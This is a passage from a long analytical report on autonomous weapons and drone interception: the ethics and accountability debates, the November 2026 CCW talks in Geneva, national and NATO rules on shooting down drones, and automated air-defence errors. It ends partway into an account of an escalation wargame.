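Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later led the drafting of the Pentagon's first policy on autonomy, describes a different problem in *Army of None* (2018). In Afghanistan in 2004, a girl of five or six walked around his sniper team's position, scouting for the Taliban. Scharre thinks the law allowed the team to shoot her because she was helping the enemy, but none of them considered it. A machine that followed only his reading of the law might have fired. Programmers could forbid attacks on children,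 but the software would have to recognise a child from the air.

Arkin replies that people also make bad decisions. A soldier may shoot because he fears for his life or wants revenge for a friend. A drone has no life to protect, so it can take more risks before it fires. In a 2006 US Army survey, about one in ten American soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted unnecessarily hitting civilians or damaging their property.

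The Russian pilots who hunted civilians in Kherson show how badly human control can fail. But autonomy would not have protected their victims, because a commander who wants to kill civilians can program a drone to attack people. Arkin's argument applies only to armies that want to spare civilians and are willing to give up some attacks to do so.

Even in such an army, fewer mistakes per strike may not mean fewer civilian deaths. Suppose piloted drones wrongly kill 4 civilians in every 100 strikes, and autonomous ones kill 2. If autonomy lets the army carry out 300 strikes instead of 100, civilian deaths rise from 4 to 6. The total could still fall if the extra drone strikes replaced artillery fire that would have killed more civilians.

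The ICRC objects more broadly to promises of precision, saying that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought widespread devastation instead of better outcomes for civilians. This is a fair warning against trusting the promises, but it does not show what would have happened with less precise weapons. The better argument for the ICRC's proposal is that recognising a tank in an empty field is much easier than deciding whether a person is a lawful target. Trucks fall in between because armies and civilians often drive the same models, so limits on where a drone may search matter as much as limits on what it may attack.

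### Who answers for a wrongful killing?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be blamed if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, because the programmers did not choose the victim, the commander could not predict the choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. If the software made an error, prosecutors may also be unable to prove that anyone intended to attack civilians.

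Sparrow's gap is narrower than it first appears. Suppose a commander sends a drone to hunt trucks on a road, and it destroys a school bus. If he knew that buses used the road, a court can judge his decision much as it would judge a gunner's decision to shell the road. If he had good reason to think the road was clear, he may have committed no crime, but the same is true of a gunner who received bad information. Whether or not the commander committed a crime, the state remains responsible for its forces' conduct and may owe compensation.

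Human control of weapons does not guarantee criminal punishment for mistaken attacks either. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after mistaking it for another building, and killed at least 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges.

Autonomy could make it easier to avoid blame, because a commander can blame the software and its manufacturer can blame the way the commander used it. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, says in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that the commander remains accountable, since nobody can hold a machine accountable. A treaty could support this principle by requiring a named officer to approve and record each drone's search area, target types and time limit. This rule would have little effect unless national law also punished officers who set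 those limits recklessly.

### Does being killed by a machine violate human dignity?

Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. A machine cannot understand the value of a life, and its victim cannot appeal to anyone's mercy. Hinds likewise told NPR that letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions is "not something that you can fix with better technology".

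Dieter Birnbacher, a German philosopher, replies that death by ordinary weapons is no more dignified. A soldier in the path of an artillery shell cannot appeal for mercy either, and his death may be just as painful. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that a person decided where to fire the shell, but a person also decides where to send an autonomous drone. The two cases differ mainly in how much that person knew about who would die. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist sympathetic to a ban, concluded in 2019 that dignity has too many meanings for campaigners to rely on it alone.

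The dignity argument is also hard to reconcile with a ban limited to weapons that target people directly. If a drone selects a truck, the driver dies because of an algorithm's choice, just as an infantryman does if the drone selects him. Evidence cannot settle whether this kind of death wrongs the victim. A government that rejects the dignity argument can still support the ban on practical grounds, because software is poorly suited to deciding which people are lawful targets.

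### Could a few people kill thousands?

In the short film *Slaughterbots* (2017), unidentified attackers release palm-sized drones that recognise faces and kill students who shared a political video. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, made the film with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Supporters of a ban showed it to diplomats in Geneva.

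Russell argues that killing more people with rifles or piloted drones usually requires more attackers, but if software selected the targets, a small group could use as many drones as it could obtain. CSIS estimates that one FPV strike takes three to six people, so 1,000 simultaneous strikes would take several thousand, any of whom might refuse or warn the authorities. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn argued in 2020 that large armed, fully autonomous swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction because they could cause comparable harm and would be unable to distinguish civilians from soldiers reliably.

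Scharre called the film's scenario far-fetched. He pointed out in 2017 that governments were already developing defences against small drones, and that terrorists could not mass-produce such weapons by themselves. Russell and three colleagues replied that arms manufacturers could produce them in large numbers, and that others would then obtain some of them. They also doubted that any defence could protect a whole city's population.

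The war in Ukraine has since shown that mass production is feasible, at least for piloted drones. No autonomous swarm has carried out a mass killing, and the swarms known to have been used in combat have been small. The Islamic State's drone campaign killed relatively few people. The danger Russell describes is plausible, but the evidence so far suggests that only states can assemble drones on that scale.

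A treaty would address only part of the danger from drones that choose their own targets. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that individuals, armed groups and criminals can easily buy or create some autonomous weapons. If she is right, a treaty cannot keep the technology from them, though it could stop companies from selling ready-made weapons that find and attack people.

A treaty on autonomy would also fail to prevent most of the killing drones already do. NPR cites a UN figure that drones caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan this year, and says people still controlled the weapons. Protecting those civilians depends on enforcing existing law.

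### Can a country under attack afford restraint?

Jamming and a shortage of soldiers give Ukraine strong reasons to want autonomous drones. If Ukraine accepted a ban and Russia did not, more Ukrainian soldiers might die.

The ICRC's proposal would restrict Ukraine less than a ban on all autonomous weapons. Ukraine could keep interceptors and, within limits, autonomous drones that attack armoured vehicles at the front. It would have to give up autonomous drones that attack infantry, a real loss because Russian assaults often rely on small groups travelling on foot or by motorcycle. Ukraine could still attack those groups with piloted drones, but jamming would stop some of those drones.

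States have dealt with a similar worry by making their promises conditional. Many countries that joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of poison gas in war, reserved the right to use gas against an enemy who used it first. Fear of retaliation probably helped keep gas off European battlefields in the Second World War. The same arrangement would work less well for autonomous drones. Soldiers usually know when they have been gassed, but they may be unable to tell whether a pilot or a program steered a drone at them, so either side could claim the other broke the rule first.

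### Could anyone check who was obeying?

Inspectors can count missiles and take chemical samples, but a piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in a software setting. An army could install different code the day after an inspection. A country with a million suitable piloted drones might convert many of them before anyone noticed.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who support a ban, proposed a partial solution in 2013. An army would keep the video and the operator's commands from each attack. It would calculate a short code, called a hash, from this record and give only that code to an international body. If another state later challenged the attack, the army would hand over the record and inspectors would calculate the hash again. If the hashes matched, the inspectors would know that nobody had changed the record since the army deposited the original hash. The army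 could keep its records of other attacks secret.

A matching hash would not prove that the original record was accurate or complete. An army could fake an approval before it calculated the hash, or leave out an attack. And if jamming cuts a one-way drone's link, the drone cannot send back a record of its final minutes.

Wreckage can fill some of these gaps. Code like the kind Ukrainian investigators reported finding after the Zaporizhzhia strike could show that a drone was designed to hunt people. But encryption could hide the code, or a strong explosion could destroy it.

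These difficulties would most weaken a treaty that banned possession. The 1972 ban on biological weapons has no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge germ-weapons programme after joining it. Rules about use can work with weaker checks. Armies already train troops in distinction and proportionality, and courts punish some violations, even though no inspector can watch every attack. A treaty could also change what companies offer for sale, because a manufacturer cannot openly advertise a product that its own government has outlawed.

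### Blinding lasers and landmines

The ICRC cites blinding lasers as proof that states can ban a weapon before its use becomes widespread. In 1995 CCW members adopted Protocol IV, which forbids the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The protocol has no inspection system, yet such weapons have not become a normal part of war. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, even though some of those lasers can damage eyes. A treaty can therefore ban a weapon based on what it is designed to do and still allow similar equipment for lawful uses.

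However, blinding lasers were easy to give up because few armies had them and other weapons could do the same job. Armies have much more reason to keep drones that find their own targets, and some of these drones are probably already in use.

Anti-personnel mines are a closer comparison because they are cheap, useful to an outnumbered defender, and explode without anyone choosing the victim. When CCW members agreed only to restrict them in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a full ban outside the convention. Those governments completed the Mine Ban Treaty within a year, and more than 160 states eventually joined. Its members have destroyed over 55 million stored mines. The United States, Russia, China and India stayed out, but the treaty seems to have influenced some non-members. American forces used almost no anti-personnel mines from 1991 to 2024, though the United States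 agreed in 2024 to supply some to Ukraine.

The Mine Ban Treaty has begun to lose members. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice in 2025, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. They wanted the option of using mines if Russia, which had never accepted the ban, invaded. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in. A withdrawal does not take effect while the departing country is fighting a war, so Ukraine announced a suspension instead.

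A treaty on autonomous drones could face similar withdrawals, and the countries most tempted to leave would be those that most expected to fight. A ban limited to drones that target people would be more likely to last than a ban on all autonomous drones, because a threatened country would gain less by leaving.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's expert group finished its work in September with a text that nearly 130 countries accepted (New Vision, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, had called for a binding instrument in August (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations to begin by the end of the year. He urged the conference to move towards a treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN's Attempt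 to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026).

CCW members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. On the opening day, 16 November, Russia stalled the conference in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Politico, adds that Russia kept out observers including the European Union, and that delegates continued informally to get around its veto. The United States then proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines.

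Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany supported an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. The split was therefore not simply between the large military powers and everyone else.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the proposed mandate changed during the week:

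| Stage | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
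| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his account favours one side, but other reports support its main points. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), in The New Indian Express, reports that the conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, confirmed that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate".

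The consensus rule gave Russia an advantage beyond its single vote. If the talks collapsed, Russia would keep the freedom it already had, while treaty supporters would get nothing. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours for this reason. The rule also has a purpose, since a treaty that the main drone powers reject would not bind the armies that use drones most.

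The delegates announced their agreement on 21 November. Government experts will work on the instrument over the next two years and report back in 2028, so the 2027 talks will take place without agreement on whether the result should be binding. Russia and the United States can veto the draft and could later block its adoption as a protocol.

Thöni said the process should work out which weapons existing law forbids and which it allows states to regulate. That resembles the ICRC's two tiers, but the ICRC wants new prohibitions. A text that only sorted weapons under existing law might leave drones that hunt people lawful in some circumstances.

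Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", though she accepted that others might view it less favourably. The Swiss foreign ministry also welcomed it as a significant step forward, in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Human Rights Watch called the result disappointing. The agreement keeps Russia and the United States in the talks and sets a date for a report, but governments had already been discussing these weapons for 13 years.

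### Ways around the veto

Support for action is much broader in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In 2023 its disarmament committee approved a first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (Convention on Cluster Munitions, *First Committee Report 2023*, 2023). The vote in 2024 was 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024). In 2025 it was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, and the United States joined Russia in voting against (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). In 2026 the number in favour rose to 163 (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). These resolutions are not binding, and a government can vote for more discussion without being ready to give up a weapon.

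The CCW itself offers another route. Under Article 8, any member can propose a new protocol, and if a majority agrees, the UN must call a negotiating conference open to all states. A majority is 65 of the 128 members, and Stop Killer Robots counts 66 that have said they are ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. But some of them may not want to go ahead over the objections of Russia and the United States. Article 8 is also unclear about how the conference would adopt a protocol, so opponents could demand consensus again.

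Supporters could also negotiate outside the CCW, as Canada and its partners did with landmines, or take a text to the General Assembly. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, and the General Assembly adopted it by a vote days later. A treaty made either way could clearly ban drones that hunt people, but it would bind only the states that joined. Russia and the United States would almost certainly stay out, so their drones would still be subject only to the ordinary law of war and their own policies.

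## When may a drone be shot down in peacetime?

A state may usually destroy a foreign military drone that enters its airspace without permission, as long as the force is necessary and does not put people in disproportionate danger. Since a drone has nobody on board, shooting it down mainly endangers people on the ground and in nearby aircraft. Civil drones may have more protection under international law. Over the high seas, a state needs a stronger reason to fire. National law determines which soldiers or police officers may shoot a drone down.

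### Sovereignty over airspace

Under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that governs international civil aviation, each state has complete sovereignty over the air above its land and its territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles (22 km) from the coast. Foreign aircraft have no general right to fly over a territorial sea, although foreign ships may pass through it peacefully. Article 8 prohibits flying a pilotless aircraft over another state without that state's special authorisation.

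ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, traces this rule to a 1919 treaty and notes that remote-controlled and autonomous aircraft already existed in the First World War. "Without a pilot" therefore means without a pilot on board, so a drone needs permission whether a person or software steers it.

A flight that breaches Article 8 is unlawful, but the breach alone does not entitle anyone to shoot it down. In 1983 a Soviet fighter destroyed a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. The following year ICAO's members adopted Article 3 bis, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight and, if they intercept one, not to endanger the people on board or the safety of the aircraft. The rule took effect in 1998. Papp (2016) examines two other airliners that states destroyed, one over Bulgaria in 1955 and an Iranian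 one in 1988. The Iranian airliner was destroyed after the rule was adopted but before it took effect.

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 3 bis also protects a drone with no one on board. A delivery drone is an aircraft, and it is a civil one if no state service is using it. The article mentions the safety of the aircraft separately from the lives of those on board, so a literal reading would cover the drone. But the drafters were responding to the deaths of passengers, and many governments have since given their police power to destroy civil drones. Under the literal reading, police might be barred from shooting at a hobby drone about to drop a grenade into a stadium. States are unlikely to have intended that, so the narrower reading, that the article protects only aircraft with people on board, is more convincing.

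Article 3 bis also leaves states' rights under the UN Charter unchanged. Byczyński's *Conditions for lawful shooting down a civilian aircraft* calls the possible exception this creates the most controversial issue in the article. A state might rely on it to destroy a civil aircraft in self-defence, but the state would have to show that an armed attack was under way, and one small drone would rarely be enough to show that.

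Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention doesn't protect military drones. The Convention classes aircraft used in military, customs and police services as state aircraft, and forbids them to fly over another country without its permission. The classification depends on how the drone is used, not who built it, so a consumer quadcopter scouting for an army is a state aircraft. A guard on the ground cannot distinguish it by sight from an identical civil drone filming a tourist's holiday.

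Even against a military drone, force has to be necessary and proportionate. States usually warn the pilot of a crewed aircraft and escort the plane away. A one-way attack drone cannot answer a radio call, so a warning often achieves nothing. But if a reconnaissance drone has strayed over a border and is already flying home, shooting it down may be unnecessary.

Aircraft of every state may fly beyond the territorial sea. Countries run air traffic services over large parts of the oceans, and some ask approaching aircraft to identify themselves far from the coast, but neither practice gives them a right to keep others out. A warship's crew may destroy a drone that is attacking the ship, but not merely because it is watching from a distance. Whether a shoot-down was lawful can therefore depend on the drone's exact position, which governments may dispute, as Iran and the United States did after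 Iran shot down a large American drone near the Strait of Hormuz in 2019.

### The German judgment on hijacked airliners

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked plane, but only if the hijackers meant to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop them. Six people challenged the law, and the Federal Constitutional Court found in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) that the power was incompatible with the right to life and human dignity where it affected innocent people on board.

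The judges reasoned that the state would be treating the passengers as objects by killing them to save others. They rejected the argument that the passengers would die anyway. Officials on the ground can rarely be sure what is happening inside an aircraft, and people keep their right to life even if they have only minutes left.

The court saw no such objection to shooting down a pilotless aircraft, or one carrying only the attackers. It still struck down the whole provision because the federal government had no power to pass such a law, as the Federal Constitutional Court's *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006) explains. The German constitution did not then allow the armed forces to use military weapons when helping the federal states in a disaster. In 2012 the court relaxed this limit for catastrophic situations. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal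 struck down a similar Polish law on airliners in 2008.

Shooting down a drone thus avoids the hardest problem in the German case, but it may still kill someone who has nothing to do with the attack. Unlike the passengers in a hijacked plane, who would almost certainly die, people under a drone face a risk that a commander can reduce by choosing where and when to fire.

### Falling debris, stray fire and mistaken identity

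General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's top commander in Europe, said in 2025 that shooting down a drone is a much easier decision than shooting down a crewed aircraft. According to DroneXL (2026), he added that commanders still have to consider where the drone is, what lies beneath it, what it threatens and how a shot would endanger the population.

When an interceptor hits a drone, the warhead may fall intact and explode on the ground. The interceptor or its fragments also fall to the ground. In March 2026 a fragment from the interception of an Iranian ballistic missile fell in the Turkish province of Hatay, though it hurt nobody. During the Russian drone incursion into Poland in September 2025, an object tore the roof off a house in the village of Wyryki, and a Polish minister later said it was probably a missile that a Polish jet had fired at a drone.

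Commanders can limit this danger by firing over empty land, but they need time to do so. A Shahed covers about 3 km a minute. If 12 km of farmland separates the border from a town, a commander has less than four minutes to identify the drone and bring it down over the fields. Bronk (2026), in *NATO Needs a Drone-Interceptor Squadron*, describes practising against simulated jet-powered drones at up to 500 km/h (270 knots). At that speed, the commander would have less than 90 seconds.

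Jamming avoids stray bullets and missiles, but a jammed drone may still crash in the wrong place, as happened in the attack on Kyiv on 2 December.

The worst mistake would be to shoot at an aircraft with people in it. In 2011 South Korean marines mistook an Asiana airliner approaching Incheon airport for a North Korean military plane and fired rifles at it, but missed. On 25 December 2024 Russian air defences were firing at Ukrainian drones near Grozny when an Azerbaijani airliner tried to land there. The damaged plane crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. President Putin acknowledged the following October that two Russian missiles had exploded close to it. ICAO has warned that civil aircraft are at growing risk of being targeted or caught in crossfire, partly because of drones and advanced air defences.

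Mistakes are also likely when people expect to see drones, and shooting at a misidentified aircraft would endanger its crew. Denmark banned civilian drone flights nationwide around an EU summit in the autumn of 2025. DroneXL reports that the authorities later acknowledged that several prominent "drone" sightings had been conventional aircraft.

### National powers

International law permits a state to act against a drone but does not specify which officials may fire. The table compares officials' main powers in five countries. The German and British entries describe bills as the governments proposed them.

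| Country | Who may fire | At what | Lesser measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | the military at its sites; federal officers; trained state and local police | a drone that threatens a protected site or event | the military's law lists warning, jamming and seizure, and allows destruction if necessary |
| Germany (bills of 2025) | federal police; the armed forces when a state asks for help | for the armed forces, a drone that threatens lives or vital facilities | the armed forces may fire only if nothing else would work |
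| Britain (bill of 2026) | authorised defence personnel, alongside existing police powers | a drone that threatens a military site | force must be reasonable, and jamming is often enough |
| Lithuania | the armed forces | any drone that enters the country's airspace unlawfully | no need to establish a specific threat first |
| Poland | soldiers, police, border guards and several other services | a drone that threatens life, a protected site or a public event, or enters a closed zone | the law offers taking control, disabling and destroying as alternatives |

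**In the United States**, a drone is legally an aircraft, and destroying an aircraft is a federal crime, so even the police need a legal exemption. Until December 2025, only four federal departments had one. That month, President Trump signed the SAFER SKIES Act as part of the defence act for the 2026 financial year. It lets state, local and tribal police and prison agencies disable or destroy drones that pose a credible threat to places such as stadiums, power plants and prisons. Officers must first complete federal training and may use only equipment from an approved list.

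The Pentagon has also loosened the rules for its own bases. Commanders could previously act only against drones inside the fence. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that new guidance removed this limit without setting a new maximum distance, though an Army spokesperson said commanders must coordinate any action beyond the fence. Unauthorised surveillance of a designated site now counts as a threat, so a commander may shoot down a drone that is only taking pictures. The Pentagon's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* says commanders should judge the "totality of circumstances" and gives each of them 60 days to write local procedures.

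The wider power is easy to justify at a base surrounded by desert, but beside a town, falling debris could do more harm than the drone's photographs would. The FAA and the Pentagon have tried to reduce the danger to air traffic. Their 2026 agreement approved certain counter-drone equipment in advance for defined conditions, so that the FAA would less often have to close airspace in an emergency (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The FAA keeps oversight of each deployment.

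**Germany** separates the roles of soldiers and police more strictly. The police are mainly responsible for protecting the public, and the armed forces may only assist them. Under the older aviation security law, a military pilot could force an aircraft off course or to land, threaten to fire, and fire warning shots. None of these measures stops a drone flying to stored coordinates. In November 2025 the cabinet approved an amendment that would let soldiers destroy such a drone. A separate bill would strengthen the federal police's power to use jammers and physical force. Both bills follow the distinction the court drew in 2006 and would allow force only against uncrewed aircraft.

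Britain's government introduced its Armed Forces Bill in January 2026, after the defence ministry counted 266 drone incidents near military sites in 2025, up from 126 in 2024. Soldiers had depended largely on police powers to deal with drones around their bases. Police can search people, seize equipment and order an operator to land a drone, but these powers are of little use when nobody knows where the operator is.

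**Lithuania** changed its law in September 2025, after two Russian drones had flown in from Belarus that summer, one of them carrying explosives. Before then, soldiers could shoot down a drone only if it posed a threat or had entered certain restricted areas. They can now act against any drone that violates Lithuanian airspace. This saves time near the border, where an unidentified drone may well be military, but it also makes soldiers more likely to shoot down the drone of a hobbyist who breaks the rules by mistake.

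**Poland** has one of the longest lists of services that may destroy a drone, and its government interprets its powers broadly. Defense One's *NATO members say they're confident, mostly coordinated* (2025) reports that Poland promised to shoot down intruding drones with or without NATO's permission. Oana Lungescu, a former NATO spokesperson, told the Carnegie Endowment (2025) that not all allies interpret their rules of engagement as broadly as Poland does.

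### NATO's air-defence rules

A fighter jet from Romania, France or Türkiye may respond to a drone that crosses into Estonia or Latvia, so the rules of at least two countries can apply. Until this year, the allies treated most of these missions as air policing, in which jets intercept an intruder and escort it away. A senior NATO official told Defense One in September 2025 that some countries had legal limits on opening fire and others needed political approval.

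In March 2026 Grynkewich told the US Senate that NATO was rewriting its standing plan for air and missile defence for the first time in decades (DefenseScoop, 2026). One reason for the change is that modern warfare is too fast for "burdensome political approval cycles during an engagement", according to Lieutenant General Jason Hinds, who commands NATO's air forces (*Sense, Make Sense, Act*, 2026). He wanted permission to fire to reach the units that would do the firing.

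NATO's leaders updated the plan at their summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July (Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Minister Tsahkna in Ankara*, 2026). The Baltic air policing mission became an air defence mission on 1 August (Estonian Ministry of Defence, *Pevkur at meeting with Portuguese Defence Minister Melo*, 2026). NATO says the new posture combines fighter jets, missile defences on land and at sea, and counter-drone systems under its top commander in Europe. By mid-September the US Air Force's senior officer in Europe was carrying out the plan (Altman, *Top U.S. Air Force Officer In Europe Implementing New NATO Air Defense*, 2026).

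The main change over the Baltic states is that commanders no longer need political consultations before they shoot down a drone in NATO airspace, as European Pravda's *NATO to expand Baltic air policing mission* (2026) reports. Großwald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission* describes a new chain of command that runs from the top commander through an operations centre at Uedem in Germany to the pilot. The Estonian defence minister said that nothing prevents the pilot from firing once the crew has identified a threat and cleared the risk to bystanders. But countries may still restrict how their own jets are used, so two pilots on the same patrol could have different orders.

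The rules of engagement are secret, but officials have disclosed some of the factors, including how serious the threat is, whether the aircraft is known to be armed, and what a shot would endanger. Anonymous NATO officials told RFE/RL (2025) that it is much easier to get permission to fire on a drone than on a piloted jet, especially if the drone seems to be heading for critical infrastructure. None of this shows how certain a pilot must be that an object is a drone before firing, or how much danger to people below is acceptable.

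Allied jets could shoot down drones under the old system, and they brought down stray ones over Estonia in May and Latvia in June. But they tracked a Russian drone without firing before it hit an apartment block in the Romanian city of Galați on 29 May. Großwald's *NATO's Sentry Triad* (2026) uses the case to argue that countries have to settle, before a drone arrives, who may fire. The Galați drone spent only about four minutes over Romania, so even a pilot with full authority would have had little time to find a safe place to bring it down.

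Faster permission also leaves less time to catch an error. Großwald observes that NATO's military command, rather than a national government, would now be responsible for a mistaken shot over Vilnius. Voters cannot remove a NATO commander, although their own governments agreed to give him the power to authorize a shot.

NATO plans to strengthen its defences again in 2027, when its Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative is due to begin counter-drone operations (Adamowski, 2026, *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year*).

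### May a machine decide to fire?

Automatic interception is much easier to justify than letting software select people as targets. Destroying a drone kills nobody on board, provided the target really is a drone. Software can also react faster than a person, and a drone flying at 500 km/h covers a kilometre in about seven seconds.

Large attacks can also overwhelm human crews. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*, count 2,500 Russian drones launched at Ukraine between 11 and 17 May, an average of about 15 an hour. Ukrainian interceptor drones had destroyed more than 3,500 aircraft by May. Russia then increased its launches of jet-powered drones from around 350 in June to 1,500 in July, and the share of its drones that Ukraine shot down fell.

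The number of drones is a weaker reason to let machines make decisions in countries at peace. Bronk reports that Romania counted 23 Russian drones in its airspace from January to mid-August 2026, which is more than in the previous four years combined but still only about three a month. Romania has to decide quickly, but not hundreds of times in a night, which is when it would need a machine.

Peacetime airspace also contains many more aircraft that nobody should shoot at. NATO monitors up to 30,000 air movements a day over Europe. If software mistook one in a million of them for an attacking drone, it would make about 11 mistakes a year. Most airliners broadcast their identity, which would help the software rule them out. Light aircraft and helicopters are harder to rule out, because some fly low without a working transponder, and a Shahed flies at roughly the speed of a small propeller plane.

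Even rare errors become likely when many friendly aircraft are flying, as happened with the American Patriot missile system. On 2 April 2003, shortly after a Patriot crew shot down the British Tornado, another battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* that the system had displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. A commander ordered the launchers made ready, but nobody ordered them to fire. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

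The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined the Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units had engaged only nine enemy missiles. With around 60 Patriot units in the field, there were millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very small error rate could kill someone. The board criticised the system's heavy reliance on automatic operation and the poor performance of the equipment for recognising friendly planes.

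People can also mistake friendly aircraft for threats when firing is not automatic. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, hours after the ship had defended itself against Houthi missiles and drones. The crew mistook the returning jet for a missile, and the captain authorised the shot. Both airmen ejected safely. Human approval was not enough to prevent the mistake, because the crew also needed reliable information about which aircraft were friendly.

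Members of Congress said that in February 2026 the US military used a laser near Fort Hancock, Texas, to shoot down a drone that turned out to belong to the US border agency. Nobody was hurt. There is no indication in public accounts that the decision to fire was automated, and better communication between the military and the border agency could have prevented the shootdown.

Interceptors that steer themselves are already in use, though a person still picks the target for most of them. Ukraine's crews typically use radar to find an incoming drone and then fly an interceptor towards it. On some models, software takes over the final chase. Poland has trained soldiers on the American Merops system, whose small interceptors can use AI to close in on a drone when jamming disrupts their signals. It is unclear how many interceptions in 2026 relied on such guidance, because the totals in *A war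 of drones* combine piloted and software-guided interceptors.

Identifying the target is the risky step. Once somebody has confirmed that it is a drone, letting software steer the chase adds little danger. Bronk proposes a NATO squadron of two-seat training jets, mainly because frontline fighters and their missiles are too scarce and expensive for the job. A specialist would search with a heat-sensing camera while the pilot kept watch through night-vision goggles. Having a second person look would also make it harder to mistake a light aircraft for a drone, but the jet would need time to reach the target.

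Fully automatic fire is easiest to justify where no crewed aircraft should be flying, such as a small closed zone around a base at night. An officer would switch the system on, set its limits and be accountable for the result. The justification depends on the zone being free of crewed aircraft, and closing airspace is disruptive where air traffic is heavy. In February 2026 the FAA abruptly halted flights at El Paso, Texas, for several hours in a dispute over the use of an anti-drone laser nearby. Officials told reporters that the laser's targets had included a party balloon.

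## Does shooting down a drone in peacetime lead to wider conflict?

Governments rarely use military force over the loss of a single drone. Experiments with American officers suggest that they would respond much more harshly to the loss of a crewed aircraft. But the experiments mostly concern large surveillance drones and measure the response to one incident. They do not show whether many minor incidents are safer than a few dangerous ones, or what happens when the drone carries explosives.

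### Why losing a machine may matter less

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg expects governments to respond more mildly to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, a theory he calls "remote-controlled restraint". A government that loses an aircraft may retaliate for practical reasons, to weaken the attacker or to show that attacks have consequences. It may also retaliate out of anger, and angry leaders tend to accept more risk. Losing a drone kills no one and causes less anger.

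A government can also stay silent about a drone more easily than about a dead or captured pilot. In his doctoral dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) notes that the United States generally refused to acknowledge the drones it lost over communist countries during the Cold War, even after those countries displayed the wreckage. It could not do the same when the Soviet Union shot down and captured the pilot Gary Powers in 1960, and the affair wrecked a summit between President Eisenhower and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Lin-Greenberg says in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (MIT News) that the summit would very likely have continued if the aircraft had been a drone.

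Governments may now find it harder to stay silent about an incident they would prefer to ignore, because they may have to explain video of it to their voters. A Hoover Institution essay, which argues that drones help deter war in Asia, reports critics' view that constant surveillance now documents every intrusion.

The theory mainly concerns how a drone's owner responds to losing it. But if losing a drone matters little, states may also be more willing to send drones and to fire at them.

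### What American officers chose to do

To test the theory, Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team acted as a planning staff at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to the same crisis. An invented country, Katunia, was in a territorial dispute with an American ally, Dakastan. A Katunian missile had destroyed an American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage had fallen in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

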